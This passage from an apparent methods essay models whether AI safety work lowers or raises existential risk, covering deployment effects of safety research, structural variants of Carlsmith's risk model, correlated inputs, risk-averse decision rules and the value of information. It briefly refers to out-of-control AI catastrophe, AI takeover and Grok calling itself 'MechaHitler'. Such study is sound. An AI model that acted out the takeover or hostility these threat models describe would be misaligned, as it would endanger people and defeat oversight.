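The sign for general alignment could change with a different estimate of how bad a bad outcome would be for animals. If aligned AI has a 70% chance of being good for animals, worth +1, and a 30% chance of being bad, worth −b, its expected effect on animals is negative when b exceeds 2.3. Dickens's default for b is 0.01 to 0.1, but he thinks someone could reasonably choose 100 or more, since a future that spreads wild-animal suffering could be much worse than an ordinary good future is good. The sign also depends on misaligned AI, which the model treats as neutral for animals. Dickens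 thinks misaligned AI could end wild-animal suffering or greatly increase suffering, and doesn't know how to include either possibility.

### Finding the missing harms

Lists of possible harms help a modeller notice what an equation leaves out. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* collects eight that its author takes seriously. Some fit into the net-effect equation as it stands, while others need a new term or a broader measure of the outcome:

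| Possible harm | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Research, recruits or publicity that speed up AI | Time lost, m |
| Misleading work that creates a false sense of security | A lower or negative q |
| Activism that turns people against the cause | A new term that depends on campaigns, not researcher-years |
| Control methods that make AI systems hostile to people | A new term that raises the risk from AI |
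| A takeover by people, if that is worse than a takeover by AI | Separate values for the two outcomes |
| Mistreatment of AI systems that have moral standing | A measure broader than existential risk |

The author puts the chance that AI safety has been net positive so far at about 60%, but has very little confidence in that figure. Holden Karnofsky thinks that the more considerations one learns about, the closer the odds of doing good come to 50–50. A simulation shows why this can happen. Adding a term that is equally likely to be positive or negative by the same amount leaves the mean net effect unchanged, but if the term is large enough, it determines the sign of most draws and the probability of a positive result approaches 50%.

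In the comments, a critic argued that the effects people can think of are a tiny, biased sample of all effects, so even a favourable balance among them is weak evidence about the total. The author replied that people know more than that and can still make some reasonable guesses. The critic is right that no list of effects can show that a model is complete. But a modeller can still add a known harm, and two people can compare models with and without it.

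### When safety research makes dangerous systems deployable

One possible harm works through developers' decisions to release their systems. An EA Forum essay outlines the argument:

1. Safety research helps AI systems do what their owners want.
2. This makes them worth deploying. Nobody can sell a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies.
3. Developers deploy a system once the risk looks acceptable to them. They may underestimate it, and they bear only a small part of the cost of human extinction, so they accept more risk than humanity should.
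4. If alignment is very hard, a system that developers find acceptable may still be very dangerous.

According to the essay, the argument is strongest when systems seem safe until one suddenly fails. If failures get worse gradually, more research reduces the damage at every stage. Research also looks very valuable if the problem is only moderately hard and the extra work could determine whether it is solved.

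The effect of research also depends on who would otherwise do it. Companies have commercial reasons to fix the faults of current systems, so outside work on those faults may only free them to spend more on capabilities. They have little reason to fund abstract theory, so outside work on theory adds more to the total amount of research. But in the worst case, theory could provide what developers need to make a nearly safe system profitable.

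The philosophy paper *AI Safety* (2024) makes a stricter version of the argument with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. A fall from four feet does little harm, but chalk improves her grip, so she falls later and from higher up. The same logic applies to AI if a failure is certain, failures of more powerful systems are worse, and safety measures postpone the first failure until systems are more powerful. The argument depends heavily on the fall being certain, because chalk may be worth using if it gives the climber a good chance of reaching the top.

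We can put the argument into numbers by multiplying the chance that developers deploy a system by its risk if they do. Suppose that without safety research, developers have a 50% chance of deploying a certain system, which would then carry a 40% risk of existential catastrophe. Research lowers that risk to 30%, but this reassures developers, and the chance of deployment rises to 80%:

```
without research:  0.5 × 40 = 20 points
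with research:     0.8 × 30 = 24 points
```

The research makes the system safer but adds 4 percentage points to total existential risk, because it also makes deployment more likely. To reduce total risk, it would have to cut the risk if the system is deployed by more than the factor of 1.6 by which it raises the chance of deployment, which means bringing that risk below 25%.

This calculation assigns no risk to a decision not to deploy. If developers would instead deploy a later system with a risk of x points, the net effect of the research is 0.3x − 4 points. That is −1 point if the later system carries a 10% risk and +2 points if it carries 20%. The sign therefore depends on what would happen after a delay, which the original argument leaves out.

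A small change in the chance of deployment could also flip the sign of the running example. Suppose developers have a 90% chance of deploying a system with a 25% risk, and the programme cuts that risk to 24% while adding 0.25 points through lost time. The programme helps if the chance of deployment stays at 90%, but does net harm if it raises that chance above 92.7%. Few people could say confidently whether safety research changes the chance of deployment by less than three percentage points.

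### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, made the argument more specific. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back a system until it is solved. Solving legible problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on illegible ones, which leaders don't understand or notice. Work on legible problems may therefore have little or negative value, while making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Dai added that once a problem becomes legible, the value of further direct work on it can change from positive to negative if other illegible problems remain.

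Several commenters doubted that unsolved safety problems delay deployment. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. If leaders would deploy anyway, solving a legible problem makes the system safer without speeding up its release. Dai replied that the argument then applies to whichever problems do delay deployment.

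Dai also summarised Paul Christiano's counterargument that solving legible problems can help researchers solve less legible ones. For example, researchers may need to learn how to align current models before they can align much more capable ones. Another commenter distrusted arguments that reject a plain improvement because other people might react badly to it, and worried more that popular methods, such as training models on human ratings of their answers, make the illegible problems worse. That would lower q without affecting the release date.

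A modeller who accepts Dai's version can treat the earlier deployment as lost time, but shouldn't also add a deployment term for the same effect. A separate term makes sense for a system that developers would otherwise never have released.

*Safety isn't safety without a social model* concludes that no technical field, including alignment, is sure to help humanity regardless of how people apply its results. In the running example, q therefore has to include assumptions about developers as well as researchers. Splitting q into one parameter for work that affects deployment decisions and another for work that doesn't would make those assumptions visible.

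### A study of structural uncertainty

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates studied uncertainty about input values and promised a second essay on structure. That essay, also on the EA Forum, changes one structural assumption in Joe Carlsmith's well-known model of AI risk (2021).

Carlsmith's model multiplies the probabilities of six steps that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur, but it doesn't account for when they happen. Bates revised the model so that the outcome depends on which of three events comes first: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war.

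The inputs came from Bates's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. Bates fixed the probability of each step at its mean and drew only the dates at random, so that any difference in the result would come from the structure. Across thousands of simulated races, the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe was 6.7%, compared with 9.8% under the original structure.

A model that uses only median dates misses cases where events happen in a different order. The survey's median date for a catastrophe fell between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060, so such a model always puts catastrophe first. But about 20% of respondents expected alignment strictly before catastrophe, and the race includes those cases in proportion to their frequency.

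In the race model, moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe, and each year of delay raises the chance of a good future with AI by about 0.1 percentage points. That is the bottom of the range chosen earlier for risk per lost year, though Bates doubted that the model was sophisticated enough to support the figure.

The fall from 9.8% to 6.7% overstates the reduction in total existential risk, because quite a lot of the lost probability moves to other disasters. Bates also admits that the race treats alignment as a single event that removes the risk completely, and assumes that time limits progress, when the limit could be money or expertise. Some survey questions were ambiguous, and Bates took a missing date for alignment to mean "never". A commenter pointed out that the essay counts a permanent dictatorship as an "s-risk",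 a term that usually refers to suffering on a vast scale, and Bates accepted the correction.

Bates doesn't claim that the new model is better for every purpose. Carlsmith's is simpler and leaves open questions on which the race model requires specific assumptions. More broadly, Bates complains that people in the field spend much more effort refining a model's inputs than questioning its structure.

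Nate Soares raised a larger structural objection to Carlsmith's model. The model makes catastrophe depend on several things all going wrong, but perhaps safety depends on several things all going right. With six independent steps, each with an 80% probability, the first structure gives a 26% chance of catastrophe and the second gives a 74% chance. Varying the 80% would not reveal whether the structure is wrong.

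Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects to another "linear" model, in which humanity survives if any one of several layers of protection holds. Grossi argues that relationships between the layers make doom more likely than it first seems. This could happen if the layers share a weakness. Four independent layers that each fail half the time all fail in 6% of cases. If each layer instead has a 90% failure rate in half of the possible worlds and 10% in the other half, all four fail in 33% of cases, even though each layer's average failure rate is still 50%.

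A commenter on Bates's work suggested running several structures and averaging their results, weighted by how plausible survey respondents find each one. The commenter didn't much like this approach but thought it would at least reflect the disagreement. In the running example, suppose the original structure has a mean of +0.89 points and a weight of 80%, while one with a deployment term has a mean of −5 points and a weight of 20%. The average is −0.3 points, so a structure that the modeller considers unlikely can determine the sign.

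### Correlated inputs

Drawing each input independently is a structural assumption, even in a model with all the right terms. Dickens noticed this in his own model. He thinks current alignment methods are unlikely to work, which led him to choose both a low chance of solving alignment and a high chance that an aligned AI would be good for animals, but the model draws the two inputs independently.

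In the running example, time lost (m) and risk per lost year (r) could rise together. If AI development responds strongly to publicity and competition, a small push may make advanced AI arrive much sooner, and the same competition may increase the risk from each lost year. Researcher productivity (q) and r are more directly connected, since r includes the value of the lost research.

To give the logarithms of m and r a correlation of 0.8, draw two independent values, a and b, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

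```
m = 0.25 × e^(1.40 × a)
r = e^(1.40 × (0.8 × a + 0.6 × b))
```

Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, r keeps its original range of 0.1 to 10 points. Only the way it combines with m changes. With the original ranges of ten times either way, the results are:

| Correlation between logarithms | Probability that the programme helped | Mean net effect | Mean, capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | +0.9 | +1.0 |
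| m and r, 0.8 | 68% | −5.8 | −1.5 |
| m and r, −0.8 | 80% | +2.3 | +2.3 |
| q and r, 0.8 | 80% | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| All three pairs, 0.8 | 80% | −5.8 | −1.5 |

The correlation between m and r changes the mean because the model multiplies them:

```
mean of (m × r) = mean of m × mean of r + covariance of m and r
```

If m and r tend to be high together, their covariance is positive, and the mean harm rises from 1.8 to 8.5 points. About two-thirds of that comes from the 1.2% of harm draws that exceed the possible maximum of 100 points. Capping therefore has a large effect, but the capped mean is still negative.

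Correlating q and r leaves the mean unchanged because one belongs to the benefit and the other to the harm, and the model never multiplies them. The probability of a positive result rises because the benefit tends to be large when the harm is large.

With all three pairs correlated, the programme has an 80% chance of helping and a mean of −5.8 points. It is more likely to help than with independent inputs but worse on average, so reporting only one of these numbers would leave out half of the change.

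The mean turns negative when the correlation between the logarithms of m and r exceeds about 0.21, or 0.35 with the caps. A correlation between logarithms is easier to judge if you ask by what factor you would raise your estimate of m after learning that r was ten times higher than your best guess. Because the two ranges are equally wide on the logarithmic scale, a correlation of ρ corresponds to a factor of 10^ρ. At 0.8 the factor is 6.3, which is a very strong connection. At the break-even correlation of 0.21 it is only 1.6, or 2.2 with the caps.

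The correlation could also be negative, if the largest losses of time are ordinary years and the smallest are the valuable months just before deployment. A correlation of −0.8 raises the mean to +2.3 points. Using separate inputs for the two kinds of lost time, as suggested earlier, avoids having to guess a single correlation for both. Similarly, writing r as p × q + u, as in the earlier equation, makes q and r move together without having to choose a coefficient.

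An input that seems irrelevant to the sign of the mean can still change it through correlation with another input. Rethink Priorities assumes that a project's effect is independent of the value of the future, but if backfires were more common in worlds with very valuable futures, the mean could be negative even if most effects were good. Correlated inputs also complicate the sensitivity analysis, because the column swaps used to estimate Sobol indices break the correlations between inputs.

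Disagreement between people also creates correlations. Suppose a pessimist estimates 0.8 years lost and 3 points per lost year, while an optimist estimates 0.08 years and 0.3 points. Both put the benefit at 1 point. If a simulation chooses a person at random separately for each input, it sometimes combines the pessimist's estimate of years lost with the optimist's estimate of points per year, a view that neither holds. The mean harm is then 0.73 points and the mean net effect is +0.27. If it chooses one person at random and uses both of that person's estimates, the mean harm is 1.21 points and the mean net effect is −0.21.

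## Reporting and deciding when the sign is not settled

The mean net effect can be negative even when the programme will probably help, so a write-up needs to give both the mean and the probability of helping, with enough detail for readers to see what would change them.

### A filled-in report

This is a minimal report for the original version, with independent inputs and ranges of ten times either way:

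| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Mean net effect | +0.89 points, or +1.00 with benefit and harm each capped at 100 |
| Median and 90% interval | +0.5 points, from about −5 to +9 |
| Probability of a positive effect | 72% |
| Break-even values, other inputs at their medians | q = 0.00025 points, m = 1 year, r = 4 points |
| Break-even for the mean | Both ends of the range for m or r 1.5 times higher |
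| Largest draws | 0.12% of harm draws exceed 100 points and supply 15% of the mean harm |
| Excluded terms that could lower the result | Riskier deployment, false security, a positive correlation between m and r |
| Excluded terms that could raise it | Public and official attention to AI risk, time regained later |
| Favourable inputs | Mean +2.6 points, 99% chance of helping |
| Unfavourable inputs | Mean −1.1 points, 30% chance of helping |

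The last two rows use estimates from two imaginary people who accept the model's range for researcher productivity but disagree about timing. The optimist's best guesses are 0.08 years lost and 0.3 points per lost year, and the pessimist's are 0.8 years and 3 points. Each person's 90% interval for each quantity runs from a third of the best guess to three times it.

A fair one-sentence summary is that the programme probably lowers existential risk, but its average effect becomes harmful if a lost year does 1.5 times as much harm as assumed. If the figures come from random draws, the report should also give the standard error of the mean.

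### Combining opposed views

A single range covering both people would run from the optimist's low end to the pessimist's high end. That gives 0.027 to 2.4 years for time lost and 0.1 to 9 points for risk per lost year, almost exactly the ranges in the running example. The example's mean of +0.89 points could therefore equally be one uncertain estimate or a blend of one person who expects +2.6 points and another who expects −1.1. A reader who sees only the blend can't tell that the two people disagree about the sign, or that they disagree only about timing.

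Averaging is still right for someone who must make one decision and can say how likely each person is to be correct. With equal weights, and each person's inputs kept together, the mean is +0.77 points. It stays positive until the pessimist's weight passes 71%. That threshold is more useful to report than the average because readers can compare it with their own trust in each view.

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the model behind the organization's Cross-Cause Fund. The model scores every charitable fund separately under each worldview, so opposed views are not combined until six aggregation methods turn the scores into budgets. The final allocation is a weighted average of the six budgets, because philosophers have not settled which method is best.

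The choice among the six can affect whether the programme is funded. Maximising expected choiceworthiness takes the weighted average of the scores and would fund the programme at equal weights. Nash bargaining requires a deal that every party prefers to having no deal. If no deal means no programme, the pessimist has no reason to agree to one.

### Rules that give extra weight to harm

Someone who maximises expected value would support the programme when the mean is +0.89 points and reject it when the mean falls to −2.98, as it does when the range for r widens to thirty times either way. Many people don't want to decide this way. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* gives the example of choosing between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second option has the higher expected value, 12 lives against 9.9, but a 99%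 chance of saving nobody.

The report separates three attitudes that people tend to lump together as caution:

- Aversion to the worst outcomes puts extra weight on avoiding very bad states of the world, whoever causes them.
- Difference-making risk aversion puts extra weight on the chance that one's own action achieves nothing or does harm.
- Ambiguity aversion counts against actions whose probabilities are themselves very uncertain.

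The first attitude can't by itself change the sign in the running example, because the model has only two final outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. If the risk starts at 25 points, the programme raises the average chance of avoiding catastrophe from 75% to 75.9%, and anyone who dreads catastrophe prefers the higher chance, however strong the dread. Under this attitude, the verdict on the programme therefore has the same sign as the mean, even when the mean is negative.

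Difference-making risk aversion is much less forgiving. Rethink Priorities adapted a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and shifts weight towards the bad end. A simple version raises probabilities to a power a:

```
value = (1 − P(cause))^a − 1 + P(prevent)^a
```

P(prevent) is the chance that the programme prevents a catastrophe, and P(cause) is the chance that it causes one. Every catastrophe counts as equally bad. When a is 1, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. To choose a, people can ask themselves what chance of saving 1,000 lives they would need before they preferred it to saving 10 for certain. Someone who maximises expected value needs a 1% chance. Someone who needs a 3% chance has an a of 1.31.

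With the capped means, the running programme has about a 2.6% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1.6% chance of causing one. Its expected value is +1.0 points, but for the person who needs 3% the value is −1.3, and it is already negative for someone who needs just over 1.5%.

This helps explain why, as one user of Rethink Priorities' cross-cause tool reported, nearly all the risk-averse estimates for the default AI project were negative, even though the project mostly does good when it has any effect. Users' accounts of the defaults imply that at most about 0.35% of simulations end with a catastrophe prevented and 0.045% with one caused. On those figures, success is about eight times as likely as harm, but someone who needs 3% would be almost exactly indifferent to the project, and someone who needs 5% would reject it. This is because the power greatly shrinks a small chance of success,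 while a small chance of harm keeps slightly more than its full weight. Rethink Priorities likewise found that someone who needs 3% would reject every existential-risk project it modelled.

Whether that is a reason to reject such projects depends on whether funders should care so much about their own contribution. If a thousand funders each back a project with a small chance of success, each probably achieves nothing, but together they may well prevent a catastrophe. Hayley Clatterbuck, a philosopher who worked on these models, became less averse to difference-making risk and more averse to ambiguity. Clatterbuck (2024) explained in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* that much of the estimated value of such projects comes from very small probabilities, and nobody knows whether the right figure is one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion.

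Under a softer rule, a change in the probability of catastrophe counts as a difference made, even if no catastrophe would have happened. Each draw in the running example is already such a change, so the only step left is to give more weight to the bad draws. One way is to take random pairs of draws, keep the worse of each pair, and average those, which gives about −2.0 points.

| Rule | Result for the running example | Verdict |
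|---|---|---|
| Expected value | +0.89 | Fund |
| Aversion to the worst outcomes | Same sign as the mean | Fund |
| Net harm counts double | −0.40 | Reject |
| Average of the worse of two draws | −2.0 | Reject |
| Difference-making, needing 3% | −1.3 | Reject |

The third rule is the easiest to explain in a write-up. Over all draws, gains average 2.18 points and losses average 1.29, so the verdict changes if a reader weights harm more than 1.7 times as heavily as benefit.

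*How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty* proposes calculating results under several decision theories and looking for options that do well under all of them. The running programme does not, and neither do many speculative projects. Clatterbuck reports that high-risk ones quickly become worse than doing nothing under either difference-making risk aversion or ambiguity aversion, but some with a low chance of backfiring still do well.

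### When probabilities give no verdict

All of these rules start from one probability distribution. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that evidence about an action's distant effects is often too limited to justify a single distribution. A rational person might instead hold a set of distributions. Under the maximality rule, that person prefers one option to another only if every distribution in the set gives the first a higher expected value.

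If the set contains the optimist's and the pessimist's distributions, the programme is better under one and doing nothing is better under the other, so the rule permits either. This is not a recommendation to do nothing, although people often read a missing verdict that way.

Mogensen acknowledges a weakness in maximality that appears when the options include a half-size programme, with half the benefit and half the harm. Maximality permits this programme because the optimist prefers it to nothing and the pessimist prefers it to the full programme, even though neither thinks it is the best option. A stricter rule, which permits only options that are best under at least one distribution, would exclude it.

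The literature on cluelessness distinguishes this problem from ordinary ignorance about the future. Helping someone across the road might lead to a dictator's birth, but so might not helping, and the two possibilities cancel out. Safety work is a harder case because there are specific arguments that it helps, such as by training researchers, and that it harms, such as by speeding up the AI race, and there is no agreed way to weigh them.

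Orthodox Bayesians reply that people still have to act, and should settle on a best-guess probability and maximise expected value. One forum critic adds that deep uncertainty differs from ordinary uncertainty only in degree, and sees no clear boundary between them. Mogensen thinks the Bayesian reply badly understates people's ignorance.

The critic's point is a serious problem in practice, because a set of distributions needs a boundary. If the pessimist's best guess for a lost year were 2 points instead of 3, the pessimist's mean would be +0.16, the programme would have a positive mean under every distribution, and the rule would recommend it. The pessimist's mean changes sign at about 2.1 points. Someone who can't choose between 1 and 3 points as a best guess can hardly be sure whether the boundary of reasonable opinion lies at 2 or 3. Mogensen mentions a set with blurred boundaries as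 one possible response, but then it is also unclear whether the rule recommends the programme.

So imprecise probabilities describe the disagreement more accurately than a single average does, but analysts still have to judge which views to take seriously.

### What better information would be worth

Ambiguity-averse people should be willing to pay for research that reduces their uncertainty, as Clatterbuck points out. So should people who simply maximise expected value, if the answer could change what they do. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average improvement from learning every input before deciding:

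```
EVPI = mean of max(net effect, 0) − max(mean net effect, 0)
     = 2.18 − 0.89
     = 1.29 points
```

A funder who knew the inputs would cancel the programme in the 28% of cases where it does harm. The average loss in those cases is 4.5 points, so perfect information is worth about 1.3 points (28% of 4.5), which is more than the programme's mean effect of 0.89 points. Capping the benefit and the harm at 100 lowers the value of perfect information only to 1.15 points.

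Learning some of the inputs captures part of this value:

| What the funder learns | Value in points |
|---|---|
| Any one of q, m or r | 0.74 |
| Any two | 1.08 |
| All three | 1.29 |

The inputs tie because their ranges are equally wide. But some are easier to learn about than others, and that should determine where to spend research money.

Time lost is the most promising input to study. A programme can trace where its graduates went and compare them with applicants it narrowly rejected. That would show whether it sends extra people into AI development, though not when AI would have arrived without them. The same comparison would measure how many researcher-years the programme adds. The model treats that number as known, so it assigns no value to learning it. Reviewers can assess the quality of graduates' research, but how many points of risk it removes will remain a judgement. Risk per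 lost year is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how fast safety work progresses just before advanced AI arrives and on what governments do with extra time, and most of that evidence will come too late to use.

A study of graduates that removed half of the variance in the logarithm of time lost would be worth 0.46 points. If benefit and harm both shrink in proportion to the programme's budget, it would be worth spending up to about a third of that budget on the study, provided the results came before the funder committed the rest.

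Funders also have to act on what they learn. The research module in Rethink Priorities' cross-cause tool accounts for the chance that a study finds an improvement and the chance that anyone adopts it, then subtracts what the money would have achieved if spent directly. If the funder has only a 50% chance of cancelling a harmful programme, the study's value falls by half.

### A model in which spending cannot do harm

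Economists have simulated a similar question with a very different structure. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of GDP a country should spend each year on reducing the risk from AI, counting only people alive today. In the model, spending x lowers the risk according to

```
risk = (1 − φ) × δ0 + φ × δ0 × e^(−αx)
```

δ0 is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how effective the money is. Jones drew the inputs from wide ranges, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%, and found the best level of spending in each of 10 million runs. The average was 8.1% of GDP. Spending nothing was best in 33.1% of runs, and spending at least 1% was best in 65.1%. Jones's slides from August 2025 have the same figures, and Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, repeats them in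 rounded form.

A run's best spending level is zero when the risk is tiny or the money is ineffective. These zeros are not sign instability, because safety work never backfires in this formula. Risk can only fall as spending rises, so a mistaken policy can at worst waste money. The average combines the best level from each run, chosen with that run's inputs known. A real government has to choose one level without knowing the inputs, so the average is not quite a recommendation.

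Jones's model appears to compare the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten years' worth, so its amounts need checking before anyone uses them. At the central values, the best share is 15.8% of GDP a year, which over ten years costs more than one year's GDP. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. With a life valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person. Counting all ten years' costs would make zero spending the best choice at the central values, and in roughly five runs out of six instead of one in three. Valuing future generations or assuming a higher risk would raise the best share again.

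### Whether to use an explicit model at all

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that effective altruists rarely ask when an abstract model stops being appropriate. Multiplying length by width gives the area of a football field almost exactly, but fails for regions so large that the Earth's curvature matters. A net-effect model may also be used where it fails, since nobody has ever checked one against a known answer. Rethink Priorities concedes that representing ignorance with a distribution can create false confidence, because the distribution's shape is fairly arbitrary.

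Defenders of quantitative models answer that the alternatives are no better. In a forum exchange about long-term questions, one participant was far more suspicious of quantitative models than of other methods. Another replied that medicine is harder to test than physics, but this doesn't make a doctor's intuition a better guide than a trial. The first participant answered that nobody can run a trial on an arms race, which is true, but this counts against intuition about arms races as well. Rethink Priorities similarly argues that informal reasoning often has the same problems in a less visible form and adds new ones.

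*A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* argues more modestly that a model helps people see where they disagree most. This reason holds up best against the objections. Someone who says that safety work "obviously" helped or harmed is implicitly claiming something about the size of two terms, and writing them down shows that the disagreement is about, say, whether the harm from a lost year is 1 point or 4. The 72% in the running example deserves little trust as a probability. The break-even values deserve more because they depend on the equation but not on anyone's choice of distribution.

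### Past work and the next project

Safety work may have done net harm so far even if the next project is worth funding, and the reverse is also possible. If early publicity brought AI forward by a year, cancelling a training programme now won't undo that. Suppose past work removed 1 point of risk and added 4, while a new project would remove 0.5 and add 0.1. The project would reduce the net added risk from 3 points to 2.6.

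The record of earlier projects is still evidence. If those projects led people into AI development, contrary to their founders' expectations, a model of a similar project should use a wider range for time lost. Evidence about the founding of DeepMind is probably less relevant to a programme for policy staff.

A project's broad category is a poor guide to whether it is safe. Clatterbuck tentatively rates AI governance and evaluations as low-risk, a pause as somewhat riskier, and work on new AI capabilities as riskier still. But *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* calls governance obviously high-variance, since bad regulation can make things worse and some measures could raise the risk of great-power conflict. Both can be right, because governance includes projects as different as publishing a test for dangerous behaviour and lobbying for an international treaty.

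With a future project, the funder can also change the design. Suppose the programme stopped placing graduates at AI labs, and this removed 80% of the harm and 20% of the benefit. The mean effect would double to +1.8 points, and the chance of helping would rise to 87%. The optimist's mean would fall from +2.6 to +2.1, but the pessimist's would rise from −1.1 to +1.4. The two would still disagree about which version is better, but both would prefer the redesigned programme to none.
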